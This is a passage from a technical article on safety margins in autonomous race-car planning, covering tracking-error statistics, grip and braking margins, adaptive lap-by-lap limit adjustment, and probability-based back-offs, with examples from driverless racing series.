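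Indiana University's car ran almost entirely on one side of its line at Las Vegas. Jardali and colleagues report a mean error of −1.02 metres and a standard deviation of 0.38 metres. The constant offset therefore accounts for 88 per cent of the mean squared error. The standard deviation of the random error is probably below 0.38 metres, because that figure also includes differences between bends and straights that recur on every lap.

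The two causes that Raji and colleagues identify, turbo lag and a bump at the apex (the innermost point of a corner), are also repeatable. Hoffmann and colleagues found that part of their car's deviation recurred from lap to lap, and they shifted the track edges in the raceline calculation to compensate. When Schwehn and colleagues corrected the planner's limits after every lap in simulation, the typical distance from the raceline fell from 0.86 to 0.41 metres in five laps. But some of the original 0.86 metres came from the planner's safety margin, so the drop does not measure repeatable tracking error alone.

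Tyre temperature does not fit neatly into either category. As the tyres warm, grip rises in much the same way over the first laps of every run, so the error changes from lap to lap but recurs from run to run. An average over all laps would be wrong for both cold and warm laps.

### What a five per cent error costs

In the run to the wall, the car brakes from 20 metres per second over the last 25 metres. If the brakes deliver 7.6 m/s² instead of the planned 8, it reaches the wall at

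v = √(20² − 2 × 7.6 × 25) = √20 ≈ 4.5 m/s

If a car braking from 20 metres per second to stop just short of a wall has 5 per cent less braking force than planned, it reaches the wall at 22 per cent of its initial speed, because the brakes remove kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. The car would need another 1.3 metres to stop. If the brakes work fully but engage 0.05 seconds late, the car travels one metre further before slowing and hits the wall at 4 metres per second.

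The controller cannot correct either error, since the plan already uses full braking. An engine 5 per cent weaker than planned is a much smaller problem. The car reaches the halfway point at 19.5 metres per second, the controller can brake slightly later, and the run takes 0.07 seconds longer.

The same applies to the 90-degree bend, where the car uses all its grip to follow an arc of radius 54.1 metres at 23.0 metres per second. If the grip is 5 per cent lower from the midpoint on and the speed stays the same, the tightest arc the car can hold has a radius of 54.1 / 0.95, or 57.0 metres. At the planned exit, the car is then about 0.8 metres past the outer edge and points 2 degrees too far outwards.

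A car cornering on the centre line at the limit for that line would also run wide after the same loss of grip. It would miss its path by about 0.4 metres but still have 5 metres of road beside it. On the wide arc, the car has no spare grip or width at the exit.

Spare grip also determines how quickly a car can return to its line. Moving 0.4 metres sideways within a second and then travelling straight again takes a sideways acceleration of about 1.6 m/s², a sixth of the grip in this example. That much is easily available on a straight, but on the arc the tyres are already using all their grip.

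Slowing down would help, because a slower car needs less cornering force, but braking uses some of the same grip. Light braking leaves most of the grip for cornering. A tyre that uses 30 per cent of its grip for braking keeps 95 per cent for cornering, while one that uses 80 per cent keeps only 60. If the controller on the wide arc detected the loss at the midpoint and immediately braked at 30 per cent of the available grip for 0.2 seconds, the car would slow enough to hold a 54.1-metre arc again. It would still run about a quarter of a metre wide at the exit, because it drifts outwards while it brakes. Any delay would add to that distance. Braking also takes load off the rear tyres, which can start a spin.

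### Steering past the peak

A controller normally corrects a sideways error by steering more. Once the front tyres are past their peak force, steering more makes the error grow, so the controller steers even further.

*From Zero to High-Speed Racing* describes a car that understeered and moved farther from its line while the controller kept increasing the steering angle to correct the error. A simple tyre model makes this response more likely. The controller of Jardali and colleagues assumes that force grows in proportion to slip angle, so it predicts that more steering always produces more force.

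With the constants that Jardali and colleagues fitted to the front tyres, the Magic Formula puts the peak force at a slip angle of about 1.6 degrees. At 3 degrees the force has fallen to 83 per cent of that peak. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the tyres stayed on the nearly straight part of the curve when the team collected its Indianapolis data. The fit extrapolates the peak and everything beyond it, where a controller near the limit most needs an accurate model.

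To recover from understeer, the controller has to reduce steering even though the car is already running wide. If the rear tyres pass their peak grip, it has to steer against the turn to stop the car rotating. Both corrections briefly take the car further from its planned path, so they use up road width.

The Unimore software has a separate mode for the second case. When the rear slip angle exceeds the front slip angle by a set amount, the controller lowers its penalty for distance from the planned path and prioritizes stability. If the car has left the track, another mode relaxes the track limit, because a sharp turn back could make the car spin.

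Test engineers decide that a car has lost control when it strays too far from its path or when its *sideslip angle*, the angle between where the car points and where it travels, grows too large. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes tests in which engineers raised the acceleration limits in steps and cut the rear tyres' sideways grip by 20 per cent. A test ended if the car strayed 3 metres from its path or its sideslip angle exceeded 20 degrees. A car can exceed the sideslip limit while it is still close to its path.

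### Repeated contacts with the edge

The minimum-time line touches the track edge many times per lap. If the error is symmetric, a car planned to run exactly on the edge will cross it half the time. The chance of a clean lap with 20 such contacts would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

A margin that holds 90 per cent of the time at each contact has only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of holding at all of 20 independent contacts. The table shows how the required margin grows if the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, which is of the same order as the errors on the real cars.

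| Margin (metres) | Holds at one contact | Holds for a lap (20 contacts) | Holds for 100 laps (2,000 contacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 0.38 | 90% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 99.95% | 99% | 37% |
| 1.33 | 99.9995% | 99.99% | 99% |

A 99 per cent chance of no crossing in 100 laps therefore requires a margin of about 1.3 metres on each side. This is only about a third of a metre more than for one lap, because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly.

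An uncorrected repeatable error has a much larger effect. If the car also runs 0.3 metres closer to the edge on average at every contact, the chance of 100 clean laps with the same 1.3-metre margin is only about 53 per cent.

The calculation treats the contacts as independent, but real ones are not, because cold tyres or a drifting position estimate affect several corners in a row. If a single sideways offset lasted the whole lap, which is the extreme case, the 90 per cent margin would hold for the lap 80 per cent of the time, since the offset could push the car over the left edges or the right ones but not both. The probability that the margin holds for a real lap is somewhere between 12 and 80 per cent.

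The shape of the distribution is a more serious problem. The last row of the table depends on errors more than four standard deviations from the mean, which should occur once in about 200,000 contacts. At 20 contacts a lap, a team would see one about every 10,000 laps. Sensor failures, patches of dust and other real causes of error may produce large deviations far more often than a normal distribution fitted to ordinary laps predicts.

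### How close to human pace the cars drive

At Yas Marina, Unimore's car came closer than TUM's to Daniil Kvyat's lap time of 57.57 seconds. Raji and colleagues report that it lapped in 58.76 seconds, 2 per cent slower.

Figures for 2024 are rougher. Politecnico di Milano's team, PoliMOVE, set the fastest driverless lap that year at 1 minute 57.854 seconds, which the university puts at 12 per cent behind Kvyat. TUM lapped more slowly than PoliMOVE in prequalifying yet reports a final gap of under 10 per cent, so the two teams must have compared different laps.

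At Imola, the fastest driverless lap in testing came within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark set by the Super Formula driver Juju Noda, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world's first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026). Unimore took pole position with a lap of 1 minute 37.314 seconds, so the gap to Noda was a little under 1 per cent if the test lap took about as long. One driver's benchmark is a lenient measure of the car's limit, since another driver might go faster in it.

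Kinetiz won the Imola race despite qualifying fourth, with a lap 2.9 seconds slower than Unimore's. None of the three cars that qualified ahead of it finished the race.

### Why driverless race cars have stopped or crashed

Most of the failures that teams and organisers have explained began with software, sensors or another car. Small margins may play a larger part than these accounts suggest, because press releases rarely cover cases where a car runs half a metre wide and continues.

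Indiana University's car crashed at Indianapolis when its software froze and locked the steering, according to *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing*. No realistic margin at the track edge would have prevented the crash, because a car with locked steering eventually runs off a road of any width. In another race at the same track, Unimore lost after its programmers entered the wrong number of laps.

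In the 2024 Abu Dhabi final, Unimore's car lost its inertial measurements for 0.4 seconds as it entered turn 5, according to *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025). The loss made the position estimate jump off the track, and the car stopped. The team later replayed the fault in simulation and let the car continue. It deviated only slightly from its true path until the uncertainty of the estimated position passed the threshold for a safety stop, 0.03 square metres (a standard deviation of 17 centimetres). If the lidar localisation had restarted before then, the car could have kept racing. A looser threshold would prevent some needless stops, but it would also let the car drive fast for longer with a poor position estimate.

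The collision at Imola in September 2026 started with a similar stop. Awan reports that Unimore was leading when a technical issue stopped its car and PoliMOVE hit it from behind. A blog post by Martins (2026), *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros*, attributes the stop to a loss of lidar and radar data, after which the Unimore car braked at about 1 g in the Rivazza corners. PoliMOVE's car detected the obstacle and began to swerve but could not avoid it. The TUM car had already dropped out on the formation lap because of a technical issue, according to Awan, or a rear brake fault, according to Martins.

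Awan puts PoliMOVE within a second of the leader, and Martins puts it 1.5 seconds behind. On a straight, even the shorter gap can be enough. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, they will not touch as long as the second starts braking before it has covered the gap between them. The PoliMOVE car must therefore have reacted late or braked less hard, perhaps because it needed part of its grip for cornering. Neither account shows which. A sensing failure caused the stop, but too small a margin to the car ahead may have contributed to the crash.

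Unimore had also been in a collision in the 2025 final, when it was leading and came upon a very slow car in last place. Its team principal, Marko Bertogna, told Professional Motorsport World that even a human driver could not have avoided the crash. The TUM car, a few metres behind, passed the slow car on the inside and went on to win. It may have had slightly more time and a different line, so its escape does not prove Bertogna wrong. TUM crashed in 2024 because its car wrongly predicted where an opponent would brake.

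PoliMOVE's spin at more than 240 kilometres per hour on the first lap of the 2024 final is the clearest candidate for an incident caused by too little grip. TechCamp@POLIMI's *polimove at the abu dhabi autonomous racing league*, a page from the team's university, attributes it only to "a series of unfortunate events". All cars started that race on cold tyres, so the software may have overestimated the grip, but a mechanical or software fault could also have caused the spin. Only one car crossed the finish line, according to Autosport.

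## Setting a fixed margin and adjusting it lap by lap

Most racing planners use a margin that engineers set before the run and keep constant around the track. It can reserve road, grip or speed, each of which covers different errors.

### Four fixed margins

The planner can treat the car as wider than it is. If it treats a car 2 metres wide as 3 metres wide, every plan stays an extra half metre away from track edges, walls and other cars. This margin covers small errors in position and steering, but a slide can use up most of it, because a sliding car points away from its direction of travel. A car 5 metres long at 10 degrees to its path reaches about 0.4 metres further to each side than one pointing straight ahead.

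Narrowing the plannable area has the same effect at the track edges, and engineers can exclude a strip of a different width at each edge and corner. But the strip reserves road, not grip, so a car that drifts into it may have no grip left to steer back. In the 90-degree bend, a half-metre strip is about 0.3 metres too narrow for a car that loses 5 per cent of its grip at the midpoint and does not slow down. If the loss begins at the entry, the car runs 2.8 metres wide.

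Planning with a fraction of the estimated grip allows for a loss of grip. If the plan uses 95 per cent, a car that loses 5 per cent can still just hold its line. If the grip is as good as expected, the controller can use the reserve to correct errors. In this example the reserve is about 0.5 m/s², enough to move the car a quarter of a metre towards the inside of the bend in one second. A grip margin does not help when the position estimate is wrong, because the car then follows the wrong line accurately.

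The fraction of grip that a car can safely use also depends on its controller. Bongard and colleagues raised the planner's acceleration limits in steps and recorded the car's largest distance from the planned path over two laps at each level. The version of their controller that accounted for all the accelerations caused by slopes and banking kept the car stable at higher limits than the simpler versions did.

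A speed cap works differently in corners and on straights. On the wide arc through the bend, a cap of 22.5 metres per second instead of 23.0 leaves about 5 per cent of the grip unused, so it acts as a grip margin. In the run to the wall, a cap of 19 metres per second adds less than a hundredth of a second but protects very little, because the planner still brakes at the last possible moment for that speed. If the brakes are 5 per cent weaker than planned, the car hits the wall at 4.2 metres per second with the cap and 4.5 without it.

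Speed caps are more useful for effects that the planner's model leaves out. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a short burst of acceleration between two corners shifted the car's weight and made the car harder to control, so they capped the speed there.

### Hard and soft limits

A plan must satisfy a *hard constraint* exactly, but it may exceed a *soft constraint* at a price. To soften a limit, engineers add a *slack variable* ε, the amount by which the plan exceeds the limit, and a penalty with weight w:

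minimise T + wε, subject to g(x) ≤ ε and ε ≥ 0

The plan uses the slack only if each unit by which the limit is relaxed saves more time than the weight w. Suppose the brakes in the run to the wall can deliver 8 m/s² and engineers set a soft limit of 7.6. Near that limit, each extra m/s² of braking saves about 0.17 seconds. If w is 0.2 seconds per m/s², the penalty for exceeding the limit is larger than the time saved, so the plan keeps the whole margin. If w is 0.1, the plan brakes at the full 8 m/s² and the margin disappears.

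Many planners penalise the square of the slack instead. A squared penalty is almost zero for a small excess, so the plan always uses part of the margin. With a penalty of ε² seconds, the car brakes at about 7.68 m/s² and uses a fifth of its margin. The time saved per unit of slack also differs from corner to corner, so a weight that protects the margin in one place may be too small in another.

Schwehn and colleagues use a slack variable only for speed caps, because a car may already be going faster than a cap when the cap takes effect, and without slack it would have no valid plan. Their limits on grip and on the plannable area remain hard.

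TUM's local planner previously discarded any trajectory that exceeded the grip limit. *GripMap* (Werner, Schwehn and colleagues, 2025) replaced this rule with a penalty, so that the car could briefly exceed the limit to avoid a collision or gain an advantage in close racing. This is sensible if the limit already contains a margin, but if the limit equals the real grip, the planner may choose a trajectory that the car cannot drive.

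### What the margins cost

The times below come from the two examples, in which the car takes the bend at constant speed. A half-metre margin at each edge reduces the radius of the widest arc from 54.1 to 51.2 metres and the cornering speed from 23.0 to 22.4 metres per second.

| Example | Margin | Time lost (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Run to the wall, 5.00 s | Braking at 7.6 m/s² instead of 8 | 0.07 |
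| Run to the wall | Braking at 7.2 m/s² | 0.14 |
| 90-degree bend, 3.69 s | 0.25 metres at both edges | 0.06 |
| 90-degree bend | 0.5 metres at both edges | 0.11 |
| 90-degree bend | 1 metre at both edges | 0.24 |
| 90-degree bend | 5 per cent of grip | 0.10 |
| 90-degree bend | 10 per cent of grip | 0.20 |

The time lost to a margin grows roughly in proportion to its size, whereas crossing the limit loses a lot of time at once. A car that plans with the full 8 m/s² but gets only 7.6 saves 0.07 seconds and hits the wall. If leaving the road in the bend loses 60 seconds, the half-metre strips are worth having as long as they prevent at least one excursion in about 520 passes. In a race, an excursion often ruins the whole result.

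The strips also add time after the bend, because a car that leaves it 0.6 metres per second slower stays slower for much of the next straight. A car accelerating at 2.5 m/s², roughly what the Audi at Thunderhill could reach, loses another 0.14 seconds on a 400-metre straight, more than it loses in the bend itself. A lap with ten such bends, three of them leading onto such a straight, would take about 1.6 seconds longer with half-metre strips. For comparison, the gap between Unimore's best lap at Yas Marina and Kvyat's was 1.2 seconds.

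*On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning* compares a plan with no margin to one with a margin at the track edges and one with a grip margin. Two experienced racing drivers followed the plans in a motion simulator, driving a 1,875-kilogram sports car on a kart circuit enlarged to twice its size. A coloured ribbon showed them the line and speed. The planner sized both margins to hold with a probability of about 99 per cent.

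The grip margin slowed one driver by one to two seconds a lap and made little difference to the other. The edge margin slowed both drivers by several seconds. Both margins generally reduced steering effort. The edge margin probably slowed the drivers so much because a kart track has many tight corners, where the width of the road largely determines the speed. The two margins were not equal in size, so the test does not show that a grip margin gives the same protection with less lost time.

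One driver beat the planned lap time on both plans that included a margin, because he left the planned line and used some of that margin. A planned margin has its full effect only if the driver or controller follows the plan.

### Why one margin does not suit the whole track

Margins add time only where the limit affects the fastest trajectory. A strip beside a part of the track that this trajectory never approaches has no effect on the time. In the 90-degree bend, a half-metre margin adds 0.06 seconds if it is only at the inner edge and 0.05 seconds if it is only at the outer edge.

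A car that has less grip than expected runs wide, so it needs room at the exit. Strips of 0.8 metres at both edges would cover a 5 per cent loss of grip from the midpoint and add 0.19 seconds. A strip at the outer edge alone covers the same loss and adds 0.08 seconds, slightly less than the 5 per cent grip margin adds. The inner edge would still need some protection against position errors, but much less beside a flat kerb than beside a wall.

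Grip also varies around the track. Werner and colleagues divided the track into cells and gave each one a factor that scales the maximum acceleration. At Yas Marina they began with low factors and raised them where the data showed that the tyres had unused grip and the software was working reliably. They lowered the factors where the controller made repeated errors or began to oscillate. The final factors ranged from 75 to 100 per cent.

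With a single factor, the team would have had to use 75 per cent everywhere, because the most difficult corner allowed no more. Varying the factor shortened the computed lap by 5.2 per cent, or around six seconds at the two-minute lap times of 2024. The factors reflect the limits of both the road and the software, so they might not suit another team's car on the same track. The team adjusted them only along the raceline and estimated them elsewhere on the track.

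Away from the raceline, even a generous margin can be too small. In the final of the 2023 Indy Autonomous Challenge at Las Vegas, TUM's car tried to pass PoliMOVE's on the outside of a banked turn. PoliMOVE's car was capped at about 69 metres per second, while TUM's could reach 78. TUM's planner penalised being close to the opponent more than leaving the raceline, so the car moved up the banking onto dusty asphalt. The grip there was about 35 per cent lower than the planner assumed, and the car spun.

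A uniform margin large enough for that patch would leave 35 per cent of the grip unused everywhere. In the 90-degree bend this would add 0.89 seconds, about nine times as much as a 5 per cent margin would. Werner and colleagues later recreated the overtake in simulation and gave the planner a map with less grip away from the raceline. The car then entered the turn up to 7 metres per second slower, stayed lower on the banking and did not spin. The map matched the simulated track exactly, so the test shows the benefit of knowing where the dust is, and TUM did not know this in 2023.

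### Moving the limits after every lap

Schwehn and colleagues adjust the margin automatically while the car drives. They start with a fixed strip at each edge and then move the edges of the plannable area according to where the car actually drove.

1. Before the run, they compute a raceline and divide the track into cells one metre long. Each cell records which edge, if any, is close to the raceline.
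2. During each lap, the software measures the sideways distance Δd between the raceline and the driven line in every cell.
3. If the distance in a cell exceeds a threshold, the software calculates a shift b for the plannable area there. The threshold prevents the limits from moving in response to tiny errors.
4. Where the raceline runs close to one edge, the software shifts only the limit on that side. Elsewhere it adjusts both sides equally.
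5. The planner uses the new limits when the car reaches the same place on the next lap.

For example, if the car passes the inside of a left turn 0.8 metres to the right of the raceline, the software moves the left limit further left. The planner can then choose a tighter line, which brings the car closer to the raceline.

Schwehn and colleagues tried four rules for calculating the shift. In the formulas, i is the lap number and λ sets how strongly the software reacts.

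- The linear rule adds up the distances from all earlier laps: bᵢ = λ(Δd₁ + … + Δdᵢ₋₁).
- The curvature-scaled rule multiplies that sum by the curvature of the raceline, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the limits move most in tight corners.
- The low-pass rule combines the last shift with the last distance: bᵢ = λbᵢ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Δdᵢ₋₁.
- The Gaussian rule does the same but first averages the distance over neighbouring cells, giving more weight to the closest ones.

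The rules were tested over five laps of a simulated Yas Marina Circuit, with noise from real measurements added to the car's estimated state.

| Rule | Best lap (seconds) | Gain over the fixed margin (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 116.70 | – |
| Linear | 114.91 | 1.79 |
| Curvature-scaled | 115.65 | 1.05 |
| Low-pass | 115.50 | 1.20 |
| Gaussian | 115.50 | 1.20 |

With the linear rule, the car's typical (root mean square) distance from the raceline fell from 0.86 metres on the first lap to 0.58 on the second, and to 0.41 over later laps. In turn 9, the car was more than 2 metres from the raceline on the first lap and about half as far on the second.

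A simple calculation suggests why the linear rule did best. Suppose an uncorrected car always drives 0.8 metres from the raceline, and shifting the limit moves the car by the same distance. With λ = 0.5, the linear rule reduces the error to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 metres on successive laps. The low-pass rule settles at a shift of 0.4 metres for any λ between 0 and 1, which removes only half of the error. At that point the old shift equals the remaining error, so their weighted average no longer changes.

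In the simulation, the low-pass rule also lost a little time on the last lap. Schwehn and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the limits between cells, which the controller tracked poorly. The Gaussian rule smooths these changes, but its gains levelled off early.

### Does the error repeat?

All four rules rely on the error being mostly the same on every lap. Measurements from full-size cars partly support this assumption. For example, the error that Jardali and colleagues measured at Las Vegas was mostly a constant offset, so shifting the limit by one metre would have removed most of it.

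But a correction from one lap works on the next only if the car drives in a similar way. According to *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing*, the error at Indianapolis grew as the car went faster. An adaptive planner speeds up the car by design, so it changes the error it is meant to correct. In the simulation of Schwehn and colleagues, almost half of the original deviation remained after five laps, and the last lap reduced it by less than a centimetre. Some of the remaining deviation may be random, and some may arise where the planner chooses a line other than the raceline.

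Random errors also make the correction less accurate. Suppose a car's random error is independent from lap to lap, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the linear rule corrects the full error of each lap (λ = 1), it also corrects for random deviations that will not recur, and the standard deviation rises to 0.42 metres. With λ = 0.5 it rises only to 0.35 metres. A smaller λ therefore suits a car with large random errors, though it takes more laps to remove the repeatable part. Schwehn and colleagues also allow λ to shrink over the laps, so that corrections are fast at first and steadier later.

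A wrong position estimate is more dangerous. Suppose the car is 0.3 metres closer to the right edge than its software calculates. A fixed strip of half a metre would be wide enough to cover this error. The adaptive rule, however, would treat the strip as a deviation from the raceline and gradually remove it, until the estimated position matched the raceline and the real car was 0.3 metres to the right of it. Only a margin between the raceline and the real edge could then keep the car on the track.

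The same applies to random tracking errors, so the method is safest if engineers build enough margin for those errors into the raceline and let the software correct only the repeatable errors. Schwehn and colleagues measured success by lap time and distance from the raceline, which don't show how often a wheel would cross the track edge over many laps.

### Other ways to learn from earlier laps

*Iterative learning control* corrects the car's commands from lap to lap without changing the planned line or speed. If the car ran wide at one point on the last lap, the controller adds a little steering before that point on the next. *Quasi-Periodic Gaussian Process Predictive Iterative Learning Control* (2026) tests a version of this on a simulated car. The corrections shrink in proportion to one over the lap number, which makes the method less sensitive to noise. Because the plan stays the same,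 these corrections save time only if engineers then reduce the margin.

The opposite approach is to change the plan. *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing* describes how to update the trajectory for the whole lap as the software learns how the car behaves. *Spatially-Aware Adaptive Trajectory Optimization with Controller-Guided Feedback for Autonomous Racing* (Wachter, Willert and colleagues, 2026) uses tracking errors to adjust a map of acceleration limits. The software raises the limit where the car stays close to its line and lowers it where the error exceeds a threshold.

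An error often appears further along the track than its cause. A car that brakes too late for a corner, for example, may not run wide until the exit. Wachter and colleagues therefore change the limits along the whole stretch from the last switch between braking and accelerating, in either direction, to the point of the error, which they call the *blame region*. This rule of thumb can still miss the cause. If the car brakes too late but leaves its line only after it has started accelerating again, the rule lowers the limit for the acceleration and not for the braking.

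In simulation, the method shortened laps on four tracks by 6 to 17 per cent compared with the same planner without learning. On a small model car, the lap time fell from 7.53 seconds to 5.29 with high-grip tyres and 5.73 with low-grip tyres after about ten laps, a reduction of 24 to 30 per cent. The abstract gives a gain of only 7.6 per cent, which is close to the difference in lap time between the two sets of tyres. The size of such gains depends on how cautious the first lap was.

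In another simulation, Wachter and colleagues placed two patches with 80 per cent less friction on the track. The car left its line at the first patch on lap 1, avoided it on lap 2 but then hit the other patch, and handled both on lap 3. The car had to run wide on each patch once before the software could learn about it. This is tolerable for a small car on a wide track, but the dust at Las Vegas ended the race on the first encounter.

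*Learning model predictive control* uses earlier laps more systematically. The controller stores the states from completed laps and the time the car took to finish from each one. On the next lap, it plans a short distance ahead and must end each plan at or near a stored state, from which the car has already finished a lap. It chooses the stored state with the least remaining time, so laps tend to get faster.

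Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Drift Emergence*, combine this with a margin that changes after every lap. They limit the car's sideslip angle and rate of turning, widening both limits after an acceptable lap and narrowing them after an unacceptable one. A lap is acceptable if the car goes at most 2 centimetres over the track edge, the solver fails in at most 15 per cent of its calculations, and the combined force on the tyres exceeds the limit by at most 8 per cent.

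On a simulated road with a friction coefficient of 0.60, the car drove its first laps carefully but was drifting through one corner by lap 11, although nobody had programmed it to drift. By lap 30 it was drifting in more places. The rule finds speed that engineers might have left unused, but it does so by reducing the margin after every successful lap. The earlier calculations on repeated contacts show that even after many clean laps, the chance of an accident on the next one can still be considerable.

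Learning MPC has also worked outside simulation. *SIT-LMPC* (2026) describes tests on a one-fifth-scale off-road car. The car began with 52-second laps on grass at about 2 metres per second. The method was 31 per cent faster than an earlier version of learning MPC, which did not settle on a crash-free lap.

### Estimating grip during the run

Lap-by-lap methods respond too slowly to a sudden loss of grip, so some teams estimate grip continuously. *RAGE* (Malvezzi, Musiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with radar and an inertial unit. The radar measures how fast stationary objects approach, which gives the car's forward and sideways speed. The software combines these speeds with the accelerations measured over the last 0.15 seconds and adjusts the slip angles, cornering forces and tyre curve until they are consistent with each other.

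In simulation, the software started with random tyre constants and found a good fit after about 20 seconds and two corners. It also ran on Unimore's full-size car at up to 70 metres per second. Over a 26-minute session, the estimated tyre stiffness rose as the tyres cooled and fell as they warmed up. The estimate ignores the effect of braking and acceleration on cornering forces. It is also least reliable at the peak of the tyre curve, which matters most to the margin.

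In the autumn 2025 races at Yas Marina, Unimore's software left the vehicle model unchanged and adjusted how much of the model's grip the planner could use in each of five sections of the track. Unimore does not feed its grip estimate directly into the planner because new tyre constants could make the optimisation numerically unstable, as Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mission Performance*.

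In each section, the software checked measures such as sideways error, understeer, oversteer and wheel slip 20 times a second. It averaged the sideways error and the steering measures over half a second, so that brief disturbances would not trigger a response. The limit for sideways error was one metre. When the car left a section, the software set the targets for the next lap:

- If every measure was below 90 per cent of its limit, it raised the targets by one step.
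- If a measure was between 90 and 100 per cent of its limit, it normally kept them the same.
- If a measure exceeded its limit, it reduced them by half of the last increase.

When the system had to reduce the targets, it first lowered how much the car could brake or accelerate while cornering, and only then how much grip it could use for cornering alone. A separate limit based on front tyre temperature restricted the car when the tyres were cold, for example after driving slowly under a yellow flag.

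The first five fast laps of the final on 15 November 2025 show the progression. The grip figures are for turn 1.

| Lap | Cornering grip used in the plan | Front tyres (°C) | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 54 | 61.58 |
| 2 | 95% | 56 | 60.30 |
| 3 | 97% | 62 | 59.68 |
| 4 | 100% | 67 | 58.97 |
| 5 | 100% | 72 | 58.78 |

The car gained 2.8 seconds in four laps without instructions from the team. The table does not show how much of this came from the smaller margin and how much from the warmer tyres. The steps followed a schedule the team had set beforehand, and the measurements determined only whether the car could continue with it.

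Two later reductions were unrelated to grip. From lap 6, a car close behind forced Unimore off the fastest line for several laps, which triggered the understeer limit and made the software more cautious in turns 6 and 7. On lap 10, the inertial unit gave wrong readings for about half a second, and the software cut the targets in the next fast section. Lambertini and colleagues count the second case as a success, because caution is reasonable when the car's estimated motion is unreliable. They intend to have the planner mark evasive manoeuvres so that the software can ignore them.

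The opposite problem occurred on a test day with old tyres. After seven laps at the highest permitted targets, the rear of the car began to slide in turn 1. The software then lowered the targets after each lap, which reduced the slide to near its limit. The car was still not fully stable when race control ended the run, so Lambertini and colleagues concluded that their limits and reduction steps had not been cautious enough.

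## Sizing the margin from the probability of error

So far, the margin has come from an engineer's judgement or the results of earlier laps. Engineers can also calculate it before the car drives, from the typical size of the car's errors and how often an error may break a limit. This margin is wider where the errors are larger.

### From a probability to a margin

Write a limit as h(x) ≤ 0, where x is the car's state: its position, heading, speeds and rate of turning. For a track edge, h is the distance by which the car is over the edge. For grip, h is the saturation ratio minus one. Errors make x uncertain, and a normally distributed error can be of any size, so no plan satisfies the limit for every possible error. A *chance constraint* requires the limit to hold with at least a stated probability p:

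Pr{h(x) ≤ 0} ≥ p

A solver would have to recompute this probability for every plan it tries, which is slow. Gulisano and colleagues (2025) therefore turn the chance constraint into an ordinary limit on the planned state x̄.

1. They assume that the real state follows a normal distribution around x̄. A *covariance matrix* P holds the variance of each error and the degree to which errors in different quantities occur together.
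2. They replace h near the plan with a straight-line approximation, h(x) ≈ h(x̄) + ∇hᵀ(x − x̄). Sums of normally distributed errors are also normal, so h has the mean h(x̄) and the standard deviation σ = √(∇hᵀP∇h).
3. A normal variable stays below its mean plus γ standard deviations with probability p, where γ is the *quantile* for p. The limit therefore holds with probability p if h(x̄) + γσ ≤ 0.

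The term γσ is the *back-off*, the margin that the plan must keep from the limit.

| Quantile γ | Probability that the limit holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 1.28 | 90% |
| 2.33 | 99% |
| 3 | 99.87% |

Gulisano and colleagues pair a quantile of 3 with 99 per cent, which is lower than their own assumption implies.

For a track edge, σ is the standard deviation of the sideways error. The 0.38-metre margin in the earlier example of repeated contacts is 1.28 × 0.3 metres.

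### A grip back-off by hand

Grip takes one more step, because the saturation ratio S depends on several uncertain quantities. On the wide arc through the 90-degree bend, a car with speed v and friction coefficient μ has

S = (v² / (μgρ))²

with ρ = 54.1 metres. S grows with the fourth power of speed and falls with the square of friction, so a 1 per cent error in speed changes it by about 4 per cent and a 1 per cent error in friction by about 2.

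Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 metres per second (0.9 per cent) for the speed and 5 per cent for the friction estimate. These errors produce uncertainties in S of 3.6 and 10 per cent respectively. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(3.6² + 10²), or 10.6 per cent. Multiplying by 1.28 gives a back-off of 13.6 per cent of S. The plan must then satisfy 1.136 × S ≤ 1, so S can be at most 0.88.

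The car therefore uses 94 per cent of its estimated grip and takes the bend at 22.3 metres per second instead of 23.0, which adds 0.12 seconds. Halving the friction error would reduce the back-off to 7.9 per cent, while eliminating the speed error would reduce it only to 12.8 per cent, so the friction estimate is the better one to improve.

### How uncertainty grows along the plan

The covariance matrix changes as the car moves, because a heading error at the entry to a bend becomes a position error further on. To first order, it follows the equation

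dP/dt = AP + PAᵀ + Q

The matrix A describes how a small deviation in each part of the state affects the others over time. Q is the rate at which bumps, gusts and similar disturbances add new uncertainty. For a single quantity, such as the sideways error, the equation shrinks to

dP/dt = 2aP + q

If a is zero, the variance P grows by q every second without limit. If a is positive, as on the unstable stretches of van Koutrik's hairpin, any existing error also grows on its own.

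A driver or controller counteracts this by steering back. With a correction in proportion to the error, of strength k, the equation becomes

dP/dt = 2(a − k)P + q

If k is larger than a, the variance settles at q / (2(k − a)). In the full version, the matrix A − BK replaces A, where B describes the effect of the commands and K contains the strength of each correction.

The table gives the results of both equations for a car whose sideways error starts with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The other values are a = 0, q = 0.09 square metres per second and k = 1 per second. The back-offs are for a probability of 90 per cent.

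| Time since the start (seconds) | Back-off without feedback (metres) | Back-off with feedback (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.27 |

Without feedback, the margin after a minute would take up half of a 12-metre track. A real driver corrects errors long before that, so a planner that leaves out feedback has to limit the time over which errors can grow. Gulisano and colleagues restart the uncertainty calculation at every grid point, run it for four steps and use the final value for the margin. The four steps represent the distance the car covers before the driver reacts.

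The stated step length is 0.43 metres, which would make the 140-step sector only 60 metres long. But the sector covers 7 per cent of a circuit about 4.7 kilometres long, so a step is probably closer to 2.3 metres. Four steps would then take about a third of a second, which is a plausible reaction time.

Their second method includes feedback in the plan:

1. They compute the fastest trajectory without any margin.
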